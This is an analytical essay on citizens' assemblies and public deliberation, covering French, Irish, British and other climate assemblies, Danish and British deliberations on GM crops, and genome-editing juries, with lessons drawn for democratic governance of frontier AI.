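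The same work responds to the objection that citizens lack expertise by arguing that residents should set the goals and acceptable risks, and experts should work within them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that many decisions about AI depend on values, and that assemblies have handled problems of similar complexity. In practice, though, members cannot sensibly choose an acceptable risk without knowing how reliably anyone can measure it, so they still need to judge the experts.

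Himmelreich's charge of duplication is harder to dismiss. Legislatures and regulators already exist, and they do not lose their right to decide because a poll finds that people distrust them. But his alternative leaves room for assemblies, since a regulator that consulted one before setting a safety threshold would arguably be more democratic. Some of the disagreement is about what "democratizing AI" means. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) note in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that the term's meaning is still disputed, and they argue that eight common arguments against democratizing AI rest on misconceptions.

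### Advising and deciding

An assembly advises if another body can refuse its recommendations and must answer to the public for that choice. It decides if its recommendations take effect without another body making that choice. A government that promises to enact whatever its assembly proposes has therefore handed over the decision, even if the law calls the assembly advisory. Fishkin asks whether Lafont would object to cases like Mongolia's, where the authorities adopted some constitutional changes that a deliberative poll had recommended. She need not object under this definition, because elected politicians made the choice and voters could punish them for it.

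Several objections to assemblies do not apply to one that only advises an elected government. Nobody has to obey it, and voters can remove the people who act on its report. Anyone who corrupted it would gain only a recommendation. Landa and Pevnick accept assemblies in this role as a source of information for voters and officials. Lafont accepts them too, provided that they open public debate instead of closing it. If members come to share a minority's view, the minority can use that result to challenge the majority. If the public has no opinion yet, as with a new gene-editing technique, the assembly can alert people to what is at stake.

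Lafont's remaining case, in which the public already wants something the government has not done, may fit AI best. Most Americans in the Verasight poll would let the government block risky systems, but officials could dismiss them as uninformed. Officials would lose that excuse if an assembly studied the question and agreed with the public. If the assembly disagreed, the public would have a reason to reconsider.

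A referendum goes further by letting everyone decide. In Oregon, a panel chosen by lot studies a ballot measure and gives voters its assessment before they vote. Pénigaud de Mourgues writes that Lafont and Urbinati would even let an assembly select and amend measures that citizens had proposed and would later ratify. But Lafont also warns that if voters never hear the assembly's reasons, their uninformed opinions decide the result and the deliberation achieves nothing.

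Other objections apply even if an assembly only gives advice. The commissioner still chooses its remit, and someone still chooses its experts. Capture also remains a risk, because the more readily people defer to an assembly, the more a lobby gains by corrupting it. Landa and Pevnick therefore want the public to treat its findings as evidence and stay slightly sceptical of them. By that reasoning, it would be dangerous for an assembly to win over distrustful people so completely that they stopped checking its work.

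Too little influence is the more familiar failure. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the debate over Lafont's work, Vrydagh (2020) points out that most mini-publics only advise, so policymakers can pick the recommendations they like. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) similarly describes how American public agencies that use AI in decisions about food assistance, child removal and policing have become good at recording what communities say without letting it limit what the agencies do. A duty to explain each refusal would make this harder to hide, though a determined agency could still write a polite explanation and continue as before.

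The defence of advisory assemblies also assumes that whoever receives the advice is accountable to the public. An elected government is, at least at the next election. If an AI company commissions the assembly, its customers can leave and its investors can complain, but the public can't vote out the assembly's members or the company's board.

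## What did citizens' assemblies change in climate policy?

Climate policy offers the largest record of what elected governments do with an assembly's advice. In *The present of climate assemblies*, Escobar and Elstub put the number of climate assemblies in Europe at 200 or more by 2024. The first three national assemblies on climate, in Ireland, France and the United Kingdom, were similar in size, but the politicians receiving their reports had made them very different promises.

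### France: a promise to pass proposals on "without filter"

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate grew out of the yellow vest protests, which began in 2018 over a change to fuel tax, a climate measure, and widened into general anger at the political class. President Emmanuel Macron responded with a national debate. In April 2019, at the end of the debate, he announced a convention of 150 people chosen by lot, organised by the state's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE). CESE's *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) gives the remit as defining measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

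The members met in seven sessions from October 2019 to June 2020, with lawyers to put their ideas into legal language. Cost estimates range from €4.5 million to €7 million. The members produced 149 proposals, including a crime of ecocide, a tax on heavy cars, and a ban on domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours.

Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in Parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations. Dimitri Courant, a political scientist who observed the sessions, took the promise to cover all the proposals (Courant, 2021, *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*). Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), co-written by one of the convention's chairs, limits it to the most fully developed ones. Under either reading, the promise did not guarantee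 that a proposal would be adopted, since Parliament could still vote it down.

Macron narrowed his promise on 29 June 2020, eight days after the members handed over their report. He set aside three proposals, his "jokers": a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a new preamble to the constitution that placed environmental protection above other liberties. He was still willing to discuss the other 146 without filter, as a member of parliament reminded the government in Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*. But ministers then negotiated over them with lobbyists, other interested groups and the members, and Courant reports that many were dropped or weakened at this stage. The government wrote its own bill from what remained, so the proposals were filtered before they reached Parliament.

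The bill became the Climate and Resilience Law of 2021. It banned domestic flights on only a few routes, those where the train takes less than two and a half hours. Its land provisions were a bigger success. According to Pfeffer's dissertation on climate assemblies, *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (2026), the law requires France to halve the rate at which it builds over open land and to end net loss of open land by 2050.

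In *Tableau du Groupe d'appui*, Martin and Geoffron (2021), two experts who had supported the convention, reviewed the bill for the members' last session. The members had wanted to ban advertising for the highest-emitting products. The bill banned it only for fossil fuels, and the experts pointed out that energy companies hardly advertise fuel anyway, promoting their brand names and renewable energy instead. The members had also wanted half of goods to be sold without packaging by 2030. The government settled for 20% in larger shops, which would still be about four times the current level.

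The members also wanted the constitution to guarantee the preservation of biodiversity. Macron had accepted a referendum on this, but both houses of Parliament first had to adopt the same text. On 6 July 2021 the prime minister gave up on the amendment and blamed the Senate (Girard, *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention*).

By then, about 120 of the 150 members had joined the final session by video in February 2021 and given the government's use of their proposals an overall mark of 3.3 out of ten. Natura Sciences, a French environmental news site, reported that no theme scored above 4.1. Some members regretted having trusted the government, and some regretted the assembly's vote against putting most of its proposals to a referendum, which would have taken the decision out of the government's hands. One interviewee in *Machen BürgerInnenräte einen Unterschied?* (Griessler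 and Stack, 2025) thought the members had been afraid of losing a referendum. Courant cites studies suggesting that the public would have approved almost all the proposals.

### Why the French counts disagree

In December 2020, the government's tracking website listed 51 measures, about a third of the total, as wholly or partly implemented. In June 2021, Courant calculated that the government had accepted 10% of the proposals unchanged, modified or watered down 37%, and rejected 53%.

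These figures are closer than they look. Courant's first two groups add up to 47%, or about 70 proposals, which is more than the government had claimed six months earlier, before its bill was ready. The two counts differ mainly in how they treat weakened proposals, which the government listed with those it had adopted in full and Courant counted separately. Réseau Action Climat, a network of French environmental groups, checked the government's 51 measures in *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020) and judged that about thirty fell far short of what the members had asked for. That leaves about twenty, or 14% of all the proposals, which is not far from Courant's 10%.

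An official and a campaigner could reasonably disagree about whether the government had made a start on a proposal or refused it. Assembly members wanted the tax allowance for driving to work to depend on a car's carbon emissions. The government promised a special rate for electric cars and said it would work towards a single scale after 2021. Réseau Action Climat printed this official comment next to its own objection.

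Many proposals also combined several measures. Martin and Geoffron had to split one of them, on limiting the advertising people cannot avoid, into seven parts. They rated two parts as implemented and two as partly implemented. Of the remaining three, the government had replaced one with another measure, referred one to the European Union and dropped one. Anyone rating the proposal as a whole has to decide which part matters most. The "implemented" rating was also generous for one part, which was only a three-year trial, in volunteer towns, of a rule that households must ask for advertising leaflets before they receive any.

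The count also depends on when it is made. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) looked at the longer term and found that France had implemented 20% of the recommendations, and another 51% in modified form. It also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. The combined 71% is the most favourable independent figure, but like the others it includes measures that the government may have been planning anyway.

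### Ireland: thirteen recommendations and a committee

The Irish parliament agreed in July 2016 to set up a Citizens' Assembly of 100 people. It is best known for its work on abortion, one of its five subjects, but it also spent two weekends in the autumn of 2017 on how Ireland could become a leader in tackling climate change. No Irish politician made a promise like Macron's, but a joint committee of the two houses of parliament took up the assembly's report.

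The Irish assembly made only 13 recommendations, so a committee could realistically consider every one. According to Griessler and Stack, the committee accepted most of them. The exception was a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming, which one of their Irish interviewees found unsurprising because farming is the most contested part of Irish climate policy. The same interviewee linked the assembly directly to the climate law of July 2021, which commits Ireland to cutting emissions by 51% from 2018 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050.

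That claim is plausible but hard to prove. Nearly four years separate the assembly's climate weekends from the law, and in 2020 the Green Party entered government, which might have led to a similar law without the assembly. The evidence for it is the opinion of someone involved with the assembly or with research on it. Still, the Irish case shows an advantage of reporting to a parliamentary committee. Its members had to take a position on each recommendation, in an institution where opposition parties also sit. The rejection of the farming tax was therefore visible, whereas in France people were still arguing years later about which proposals the government had rejected.

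### The United Kingdom: advice to the wrong branch

Climate Assembly UK met in 2020, over three weekends and three online sessions, to consider how the country should reach net zero emissions. Parliament commissioned the 108-member assembly to help it hold the government to account. In France, by contrast, politicians treated the citizens' convention almost as a political chamber in its own right, according to Carnegie Endowment (2020). The French budget was also nearly ten times larger.

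The British assembly did some things better than the French one. Unlike the French organisers, its organisers took account of people's concern about climate change when they selected members. Members heard from advocates of very different positions as well as neutral experts, according to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD). But ministers had never agreed to do anything with the result. The remit was also so broad that members had to divide the topics among small groups, and some officials then doubted that the conclusions represented the whole assembly, let alone the country.

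Pfeffer found no recommendation from Climate Assembly UK that changed a government decision. Many of the recommendations repeated what the government was already doing or planning. The members could have avoided this if ministries had told them in detail what was already under way, but an assembly that hears a great deal from ministries may come to think like them.

### Six assemblies and 488 recommendations

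Pfeffer and eight co-authors tried to estimate what governments would have done without their assemblies. They studied five national assemblies and one in the state of Berlin, which together made 488 recommendations. Two coders worked on each one.

The coders first compared the ambition of each recommendation with the policy in force when the assembly started. They rated it as more ambitious if it required the government to go further, less ambitious if it was clearly weaker or narrower, and neither if the difference was vague or minor. They rated 328 recommendations (67%) as more ambitious and 132 (27%) as neither. The only one rated less ambitious was the German assembly's rejection of technology for capturing and storing carbon, in favour of peatlands and trees. The coders could not rate about 6% because they lacked the information or the scale did not apply.

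Part of the gap between the assemblies' recommendations and government policy comes from the remit, so the gap alone doesn't show that the public wants stronger climate policy than its politicians do. People asked for solutions to a crisis are unlikely to propose doing less about it, and they can leave out measures they dislike. The French members left out a carbon tax, the kind of measure that had started the protests. In Finland, where a citizens' jury had to evaluate the government's proposals instead of writing its own, the results were reportedly less ambitious. The scale is also coarse, since a campaign to praise local living scores the same as a ban on domestic flights. An assembly asked how to make frontier AI safer would probably recommend more than current law requires because of its remit, whatever the wider public thought.

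The coders then assessed the effect on decisions. They counted a recommendation as having had an impact only if the government would not have made the same decision at that time without it. They had 410 documents and the testimony of 76 people, including ministry officials who had worked on the policies. For each piece of evidence, they asked how likely it would be if the recommendation had made a difference, and how likely if it had not. The ratio of the two likelihoods shows how much the evidence should change one's mind.

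Suppose, hypothetically, that ministers would announce "we have followed the assembly" in 90% of cases where it had influenced them and in 80% of cases where it had not. The announcement would then multiply the odds of a real influence by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. An official's testimony that the ministry had been losing an argument until the assembly took its side is much stronger evidence, because an official is unlikely to say this if it did not happen. The coders made these comparisons by judgement, without figures. They recorded high uncertainty for the 62 recommendations (13%) where neither explanation was clearly more likely.

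| Assembly | Called by | Members | Budget | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | Government | 150 | €4.5 million | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens' initiative and state government | 100 | €450,000 | 2 (4%) |
| Austria, 2022 | Citizens' initiative and government | 100 | €2 million | 1 (1%) |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | 108 | £520,000 | 0 |
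| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and government | 105 | £1.4 million | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society group | 160 | €1.9 million | 0 |

Pfeffer found that 51 of the 488 recommendations changed a decision, and 48 of those were French. Averchenkova and her colleagues found that 71% of the French recommendations appeared in policy in some form. Comparing the two studies suggests that more than half of that 71% would have become policy anyway, though the comparison is rough because their methods differed.

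Official tallies can be misleading. Berlin's government announced that it had fully or partly taken up 43 of the 47 recommendations, but Pfeffer's team could find only two that had made any difference. If a company published a similar tally for an assembly on its AI models, the public would learn very little unless the company also published what it had planned before the assembly.

The recommendations that influenced policy mostly advanced policies that already existed or were planned. In 29 cases they added substance to such a policy, and in 29 they strengthened or sped one up. Eight introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered, and seven broke a deadlock (some did more than one). One of these deadlocks was over the French rule on building over open land. Officials told Pfeffer's team that the convention had turned a long-lost battle between ministries into a victory,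 and that it had helped the ecology ministry win other arguments against the economy ministry.

No advisory climate assembly got a government to reverse its position, or a government or company to abandon a plan. This matters for frontier AI, where some of the strongest proposals would require a government or company to stop something it intends to do. However, climate assemblies had few chances to achieve this, because they were mostly asked for new measures.

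The study has weaknesses. An ecology ministry official who used the convention to beat a rival ministry may overrate its importance. The researchers followed each assembly for only one to three years, so they would miss an idea that a later government picked up. Most of the more than 450 people they contacted did not take part.

### Why France was different

Pfeffer attributes the French result to political leadership. Macron gave the convention a role close to that of a lawmaker and ordered the government to draft a bill from its proposals. In Berlin, by contrast, officials expected the assembly to add to existing plans. Although Macron partly broke his promise, it still gave journalists, campaigners and opposition parties a standard to hold him to, and the pressure grew as the government diluted the proposals.

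None of the other assemblies had a comparable sponsor. A civil society group ran the German one without an official link to the government, hoping to influence coalition talks after an election. In Austria, the Conservatives came to treat the assembly as a project of the Greens, their coalition partners. In Berlin, a single minister used the assembly to put pressure on coalition partners. Some members of the Scottish government thought Parliament had imposed their assembly on them. In a study of the Scottish case, *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, Einhauser (2025) also blames the sometimes poor quality of the recommendations.

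Only one of the six cases succeeded, so the comparison cannot show which feature made the difference. Besides the president's promise, the French convention had the largest budget, a legal team, and a government frightened by months of street protest. A president who made the same promise in a calm year, on a subject few people were protesting about, might not keep it. The comparison does show that good procedure is not enough, since Scotland ran a sophisticated process over seven weekends and changed no decisions.

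Leadership alone was not enough either, since two-thirds of the French proposals had no clear effect. One official told Pfeffer's team that a proposal's fate depended on whether opposition to it was "sufficiently violent and strong". The ministries also cited conflicts with the constitution or EU law, vague wording, and costs they thought the members had not considered.

This is a problem for people who want an assembly on AI because they distrust those in charge. The one climate assembly with substantial influence had it because a powerful leader chose to give it, and that leader later took some of it back. An assembly therefore works better as a tool for a leader who wants to act and needs support than as a check on a leader who does not want to act. Pfeffer suggests that assemblies may need powers of their own, but that would bring back the objections that Lafont and others raise against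 binding assemblies.

### What participants and observers thought

Impressions of the assemblies hardly match these measurements. In February 2022, Griessler and Stack interviewed seven organisers and researchers about the assemblies in France, Ireland, Germany and Scotland. The two who discussed France were the most critical, although one also said the outcome could be seen as a bottle half full or half empty. A German interviewee called the German assembly an "80 percent success", but Pfeffer found that it had changed nothing.

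The German assembly's recommendations largely matched what the incoming government already wanted. The similar ideas in the coalition agreement looked like influence to someone who had worked on the assembly, but like coincidence to a researcher asking what would have happened without it. Both may be partly right, because the interviews took place only months after the coalition agreement and the interviewees had a broader idea of influence, which included the quality of public debate.

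Macron's promise to the French assembly raised expectations so high that the assembly looked like a failure despite its unusual influence. Public complaints that he was not keeping his promise pushed the government to adopt more of the assembly's proposals, but also convinced people that it had adopted few. A commissioner that wants an assembly to be seen as legitimate might do better to make a modest promise and keep it in full, though the French case suggests that a modest promise would have produced less policy. A commissioner that wants an assembly on AI both to change decisions and to be trusted may have to choose how much of one to risk for the other.

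Other reviews broadly agree that national climate assemblies have had little effect on policy. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a British research centre's briefing based on 25 publications, finds that few assemblies have clearly affected policy, although members learn a lot, often become more concerned about the climate and change their own behaviour. It adds that effects may take longer to appear than evaluators usually allow.

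The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, is more hopeful about local assemblies. Its *Citizens’ Assemblies and the Climate Emergency*, based on published research and interviews, concludes that assemblies have had more influence locally than nationally and contribute most "when they have teeth". It attributes weak results to overly broad remits, too little time and money, and poor connections with the public. The local advantage is uncertain, though, because an earlier study of two local citizens' juries in Britain found that at best they had added momentum to policies already planned. Frontier AI also has no obvious local equivalent, since a town can refuse a data centre but cannot decide how a company tests a model.

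### How the parties reacted

French parties judged the convention mostly by whether they liked its proposals. Left-wing parties wanted to take up the radical ones, while right-wing parties complained that the proposals went too far and that the convention was biased and badly organised. However, an interviewee told Griessler and Stack that these critics had not followed the convention closely.

Some of the criticism still had substance. Courant, who admired the members' commitment, notes that nobody checked whether they held a range of views. They worked in five groups of 30, so most of them voted on measures they had never examined. Many speakers either agreed with one another or left their disagreements unstated. Speaking time was also unequal, though not in the direction the right suspected. An ecology ministry representative had 50 minutes before the whole convention, while a think tank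 that wanted the economy to stop growing had five. Some of the people Pfeffer's team interviewed thought members had heard too little from business.

France has large populist parties on both the left and the right, which makes it a useful test of whether an assembly can win over politicians who accuse elites of ignoring the people. *Deliberation is no silver bullet for the 'problem' of populism* (Jacobs) examines how these parties responded to the convention. La France Insoumise, on the left, welcomed its results and the Rassemblement National, on the right, rejected them, each repeating the position it already held. La France Insoumise also made clear that its own manifesto took precedence wherever the convention differed from it.

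Jacobs concludes that populist parties respond to citizens' assemblies much as other parties do. In Germany, too, the Greens, the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats each picked the parts of the assembly's report that suited them. He distinguishes populist parties from their voters, since citizens with populist attitudes tend to support assemblies more than other people do, and those who take part are just as satisfied as other participants. A populist voter in France might therefore have liked the idea of the convention, then heard from the party she trusted that it had reached the wrong answer.

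## What did public deliberation do for trust in genetic technology?

Genetic technology is a closer precedent for frontier AI than climate policy, because climate assemblies did not have to judge a new product that a few companies were racing to sell. Experts developed genetic technology quickly, companies that many people distrusted sold it, and governments had to regulate something most voters knew little about. From 1987, several countries asked groups of citizens to judge it. The early exercises dealt mostly with genetically modified (GM) crops. The later ones dealt with genome editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place, including in human embryos.

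### Denmark: deliberating under a ban

The Danish Parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage informed public debate and give independent advice, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. A year later the Board held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. At these conferences, a panel of lay people heard from experts and officials, deliberated, and wrote a report on what they agreed on. The Board published the report and sent it to politicians in government and Parliament, according to Participedia, a wiki about public participation. The Board organised more than 20 deliberations between 1987 and 2011. At least five of its consensus conferences concerned biotechnology, on subjects including mapping the human genome and gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes.

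The Danish Board of Technology set the questions for its panels and allowed them to answer no. In September 1995 it brought lay people together in Copenhagen for four days and asked them, among other things, whether Denmark should permit gene therapy at all. According to the Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, Parliament had not yet made its decisions on the subject, so the panel's advice came in time to be useful.

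After the 1987 conference, Parliament decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a research programme. It may have done so because of the panel, but Denmark was already cautious. Toft's *Denmark* (1996) describes how a heated public debate led to a 1986 law that virtually banned the release of GM organisms. Parliament did not think a law alone could establish public trust, so it also paid for an information campaign from 1987 to 1990. In 1991 it relaxed the ban in response to a European directive.

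It is hard to say whether the conferences made Danes more trusting. The ban, the campaign and the first conferences came within a few years of one another, so a survey that found a rise in trust could not have shown that the conferences caused it. The ban may also have helped the panels, because companies could not present them with a product already in the fields and members did not have to demand a halt to be taken seriously. A Danish panel on GM food asked for very strict regulation and full information for consumers, not a complete ban (Participedia). An assembly on frontier AI would start with products already in use, because companies release their models without waiting for an assembly.

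Even a well-known institution of this kind depends on political support. The public Board lasted until 2011, and a private foundation now continues its work.

### Britain and France borrow the method

Britain tried the Danish procedure in 1994, when the Science Museum and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which funds research in the field, organised a conference on plant biotechnology. The 16 panel members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and an A-level student, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. They spent two weekends preparing seven questions, then debated them with experts for three days in front of journalists and the public, Times Higher Education reported at the time. Britain did not copy the Danish procedure's link to parliament. The panel considered how the country should regulate plant biotechnology, but neither organiser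 could act on its advice.

The conference took place before GM crops had caused much public concern. By the end of the decade, retailers had withdrawn a GM tomato paste, scientists were arguing in public over the safety of GM potatoes, and campaigners were trying to destroy trial crops. Few other people were in a position to learn from the 16 members.

France held a consensus conference on GM crops in 1998, when opposition to GM food was nearing its peak in much of Europe, so the panel had to address a public that had already begun to take sides. Marris and Joly, who studied why so many countries chose this subject, note that the Danes had taken it up 11 years earlier, while genetic technology was still at an early stage.

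### "GM Nation?": 20,000 volunteers and 77 recruits

In 2003 the British government sponsored a much larger exercise. Earlier governments had badly mishandled mad cow disease in the 1990s, and a House of Lords committee had warned of a "crisis of trust" in science policy. GM food had already been on sale, but the government had not yet decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. An official advisory commission on biotechnology then recommended a national debate before that decision. In July 2002 the responsible minister, Margaret Beckett, agreed and promised to listen to what people said.

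*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, gives the fullest account of what followed. An independent Steering Board, with members from every side of the argument, oversaw the debate and tried to let the public set the questions. In November 2002 its contractors held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people each, eight for the general public and one for people already active on the issue. The organisers used what they heard there to design the debate and its materials. The government commissioned separate reviews of the science and the economics.

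The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003, and anyone could take part. About 1,000 people attended six large national meetings. Local authorities and other big organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups held over 600. The organisers estimated total attendance at 20,000. They also distributed a form with 13 questions about attitudes to GM, on paper and online, and received 36,553 replies.

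The Board knew that people who give up an evening to discuss GM crops are unlikely to be typical, so it also recruited 77 people to reflect the make-up of the population and divided them into ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject, using the official material and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of what they read and whom they talked to. They answered the 13 questions before they started and again at the beginning of the second meeting.

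The debate's open meetings reached many people but could not show what the public thought. The recruited groups looked more like the public, but a sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The margin was probably larger here because members of a group influence one another.

### Did learning turn people against GM?

The Board's report, published in September 2003, found that people were generally uneasy about GM, that there was little support for growing the crops commercially in the near future, and that many participants distrusted both the government and multinational companies. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) highlighted the report's most striking claim, that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the subject.

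The biotechnology industry's trade body replied that public meetings were not the same as public opinion. McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald that the trade body claimed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, and that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this claim. Two researchers, Campbell and Townsend, made a more careful criticism in a letter to Nature. They wrote that the sample was large but not random, and was likely to attract people with strong opinions.

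The evaluators tested this by putting the debate's questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people straight after it ended. They found that participants had been more negative about GM food than the public. In the survey, published as Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. People were also more ambivalent than the open meetings suggested. While 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries.

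If committed opponents were the keenest participants, the most engaged people would tend to be the most hostile even if nobody changed their mind. The recruited groups are better evidence because their members had not sought out the debate. The BBC reported that people who started with little knowledge, as most of these recruits probably did, became more sceptical as they learned. Unlike committed opponents, they also became more willing to accept that GM might bring some long-term benefits.

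The Board presented these groups as a "control", which, the Open University explains, let it argue that the wider public's values were not completely different from those of an activist minority. The groups controlled only for self-selection. To measure the effect of deliberation, the organisers would also have needed similar people who answered the questions twice without discussing anything. National polls offer a crude substitute. Between February and the summer of 2003, opposition to GM food fell from 56% to 36%, while the share who neither supported nor opposed it rose from 25% to 39%. Since the recruits grew more sceptical while the country grew more neutral, the news of those months is unlikely to explain the recruits' change. Learning about GM probably made them more wary, but with only 77 people this conclusion is tentative.

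This matters for AI companies that expect people to favour the technology more once they understand it. Rowe and colleagues describe the same expectation among British officials, who had long blamed public opposition on ignorance of technical facts.

### What happened to trust

Unusually for a public deliberation, surveys measured what the wider public thought of the regulators before and after "GM Nation?". The pollster MORI asked 296 people about GM food in July 2002, and the evaluators repeated many of the questions in a survey a year later.

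| Statement | July 2002 | July–September 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the government adequately regulates GM food | 20% agree, 41% disagree | 19% agree, 55% disagree |
| GM food needs regulators separate from government | 59% agree | 79% agree |
| I would like to be personally consulted on GM policy | 27% agree | 45% agree |

Confidence in the government did not rise, and active distrust grew by 14 points as people who had been neutral or had no opinion came to distrust it. Changes this large are very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

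These changes may still have had little to do with the debate. The same surveys also asked how concerned people were about subjects that had not had a national debate. Concern about GM food rose by 14 points, but concern about radioactive waste and about radiation from mobile phones each rose by 11, and concern about genetic testing by 10. Some of this may come from a change in the survey, which asked each person about only one of these subjects in 2002 and all of them in 2003. The public mood had also worsened. Britain had gone to war in Iraq in the meantime, and Taylor-Gooby reports in *Social Divisions of Trust* that people in later discussion groups named the government's use of evidence about Iraqi weapons as especially damaging to their trust.

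The debate also could not have reached many people directly. Attendance of 20,000 amounts to about one person in 3,000, so nearly everyone in the survey either heard of it through the media or did not hear of it at all. Those who did hear of it learned that participants were uneasy and distrusted the government, which was unlikely to reassure them. The figures cannot show that the debate reduced trust, but they make it very hard to argue that it restored any.

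Later research suggests a reason. In an official survey that Taylor-Gooby discusses, 81% of people supported public consultation on science, but about 70% thought the government did not listen to the results and three-quarters thought it did not act on them. A consultation is unlikely to build trust among people who expect ministers to ignore it, unless ministers visibly act on the results.

Taylor-Gooby also found that among middle-class people and graduates, those more sceptical of the government trusted it less, while among working-class people and those with less education, the more sceptical trusted it slightly more. He suggests that people with little power to challenge the authorities may doubt them and still feel they have no choice but to rely on them. If he is right, a high trust score in a survey may partly measure resignation, and an assembly that aimed only to raise the score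 could miss the people with the most reason to complain.

### What the government did with the result

*On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government had pledged to take lay views into account alongside expert advice when it decided on growing GM crops commercially. Researchers disagree about whether it did. Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence to be minor, because ministers later set policy on other grounds, without clear input from the results. Taylor-Gooby thought the debate had considerable impact, and that the views people expressed seemed to help turn the government away from the course it had preferred.

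Rowe and colleagues looked for traces of the debate in the government's decisions, while Taylor-Gooby compared what ministers had wanted with what happened. By early 2005 there was no immediate prospect of anyone growing GM crops commercially in Britain, and the government closed the advisory commission that had proposed the debate, saying it had no obvious key issues left to address. But the debate is not the only possible cause of the lack of commercial growing. Many food retailers and manufacturers had already excluded GM ingredients because their customers did not want them, and the government's own economic review had concluded that the crops' prospects depended mainly on public attitudes. In June 2005 Britain also backed a European Commission attempt to overturn bans on GM crops in five other countries, which ministers would have been unlikely to do if their own public had persuaded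 them.

Opponents of GM food may thus have got most of what they wanted through the market, without much help from the debate. Shoppers could refuse to buy it, and supermarkets could refuse to stock it. People who distrust AI companies have less of this power, because many use the products anyway and a boycott would not protect them from a dangerous model that other people used.

The evaluators also criticised the shortage of time and money, although participants enjoyed the events studied and generally thought the organisers competent and fair. The Steering Board did not settle its objectives until after the first workshop, and several of them, such as being "innovative", were impossible to measure. The budget did not cover an evaluation, so the evaluators worked without payment and had no say in the early planning. If they had not offered to work unpaid, there would have been no representative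 survey to compare with the 36,553 forms.

### Genome editing: two juries and no decision-maker

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited human embryos, which led to the birth of three children. A court later sent him to prison. Such edits are heritable, meaning they pass to later generations. When two countries held citizens' juries on the subject, no country's law clearly permitted it, so the public was again considering a technology that was not legally available.

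The Australian jury brought 23 people to Canberra for four days in June 2021. Its interim report, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Genome Editing* (2021), lists 12 recommendations on heritable and non-heritable editing, embryo research and mitochondrial donation, a way of preventing certain inherited diseases. University researchers set the question, which asked under what conditions human genome editing might be acceptable. This wording encourages members to list conditions and makes outright refusal a little awkward. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*, by Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues, reports that most of the experts and citizens they consulted were cautiously optimistic, provided that governments regulate the technology properly and make access fair. The University of Canberra, which helped to run the jury, reports that regulators received its work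 well, but this is weaker evidence of influence than a regulator naming something it changed.

The British jury met in September 2022 to discuss whether the government should, under any circumstances, consider changing the law to allow editing embryos for serious genetic conditions. Wellcome Connecting Science, which does public engagement work, paid for the jury and set its question. It belongs to the same legal entity as the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a major centre for genome research.

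The 21 members of the UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing all had a genetic condition or a close relative with one, so they were not a sample of the public. They had answered an open call through patient organisations. The organisers reasoned that these families would be the first to be offered the treatment. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes how they chose 24 people at random from 95 eligible applicants, with quotas that favoured women, people of reproductive age and ethnic minorities. Three of those chosen, all Black British, fell ill and could not attend, which left 13 White British members out of 21. The organisers also told the members to assume that editing would one day be completely accurate. This let them concentrate on ethics, but it excluded doubts about accuracy, which many outsiders would raise first.

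After four days and evidence from ten expert witnesses, the jury voted 17 to 4 that the government should consider changing the law. It attached 15 recommendations, including that doctors use editing only where there was no alternative, and never for enhancement. The independent *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* (Curato, Parry and van Dijk, 2023) notes that some members had asked whether the cautious wording of the question pushed them towards yes. Their concern is understandable, because someone who opposes editing today but can imagine a single case that might justify a debate has to vote yes.

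Wellcome simplified the jury's decision when it announced a vote "in favour of editing human embryos". GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, pointed out that the jury had voted only to consider changing the law, and objected that Wellcome had selected and briefed the members itself. GMWatch would probably have disliked a yes vote from any jury, but Wellcome's conflict of interest was real enough that a neutral reader could share the suspicion. An AI company that ran its own assembly would invite the same objection.

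Members mostly found the process fair but expected little of it, and one predicted that others would manipulate the results "to fulfil selfish aims". No regulator or parliament had commissioned the jury, so nobody had to reply to it. The organisers promised a briefing for policymakers, but two years later Network23's *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024) reported that it was still not available. The evaluators surveyed only the people present, so we can't tell whether the jury changed how the wider public saw embryo editing or its promoters.

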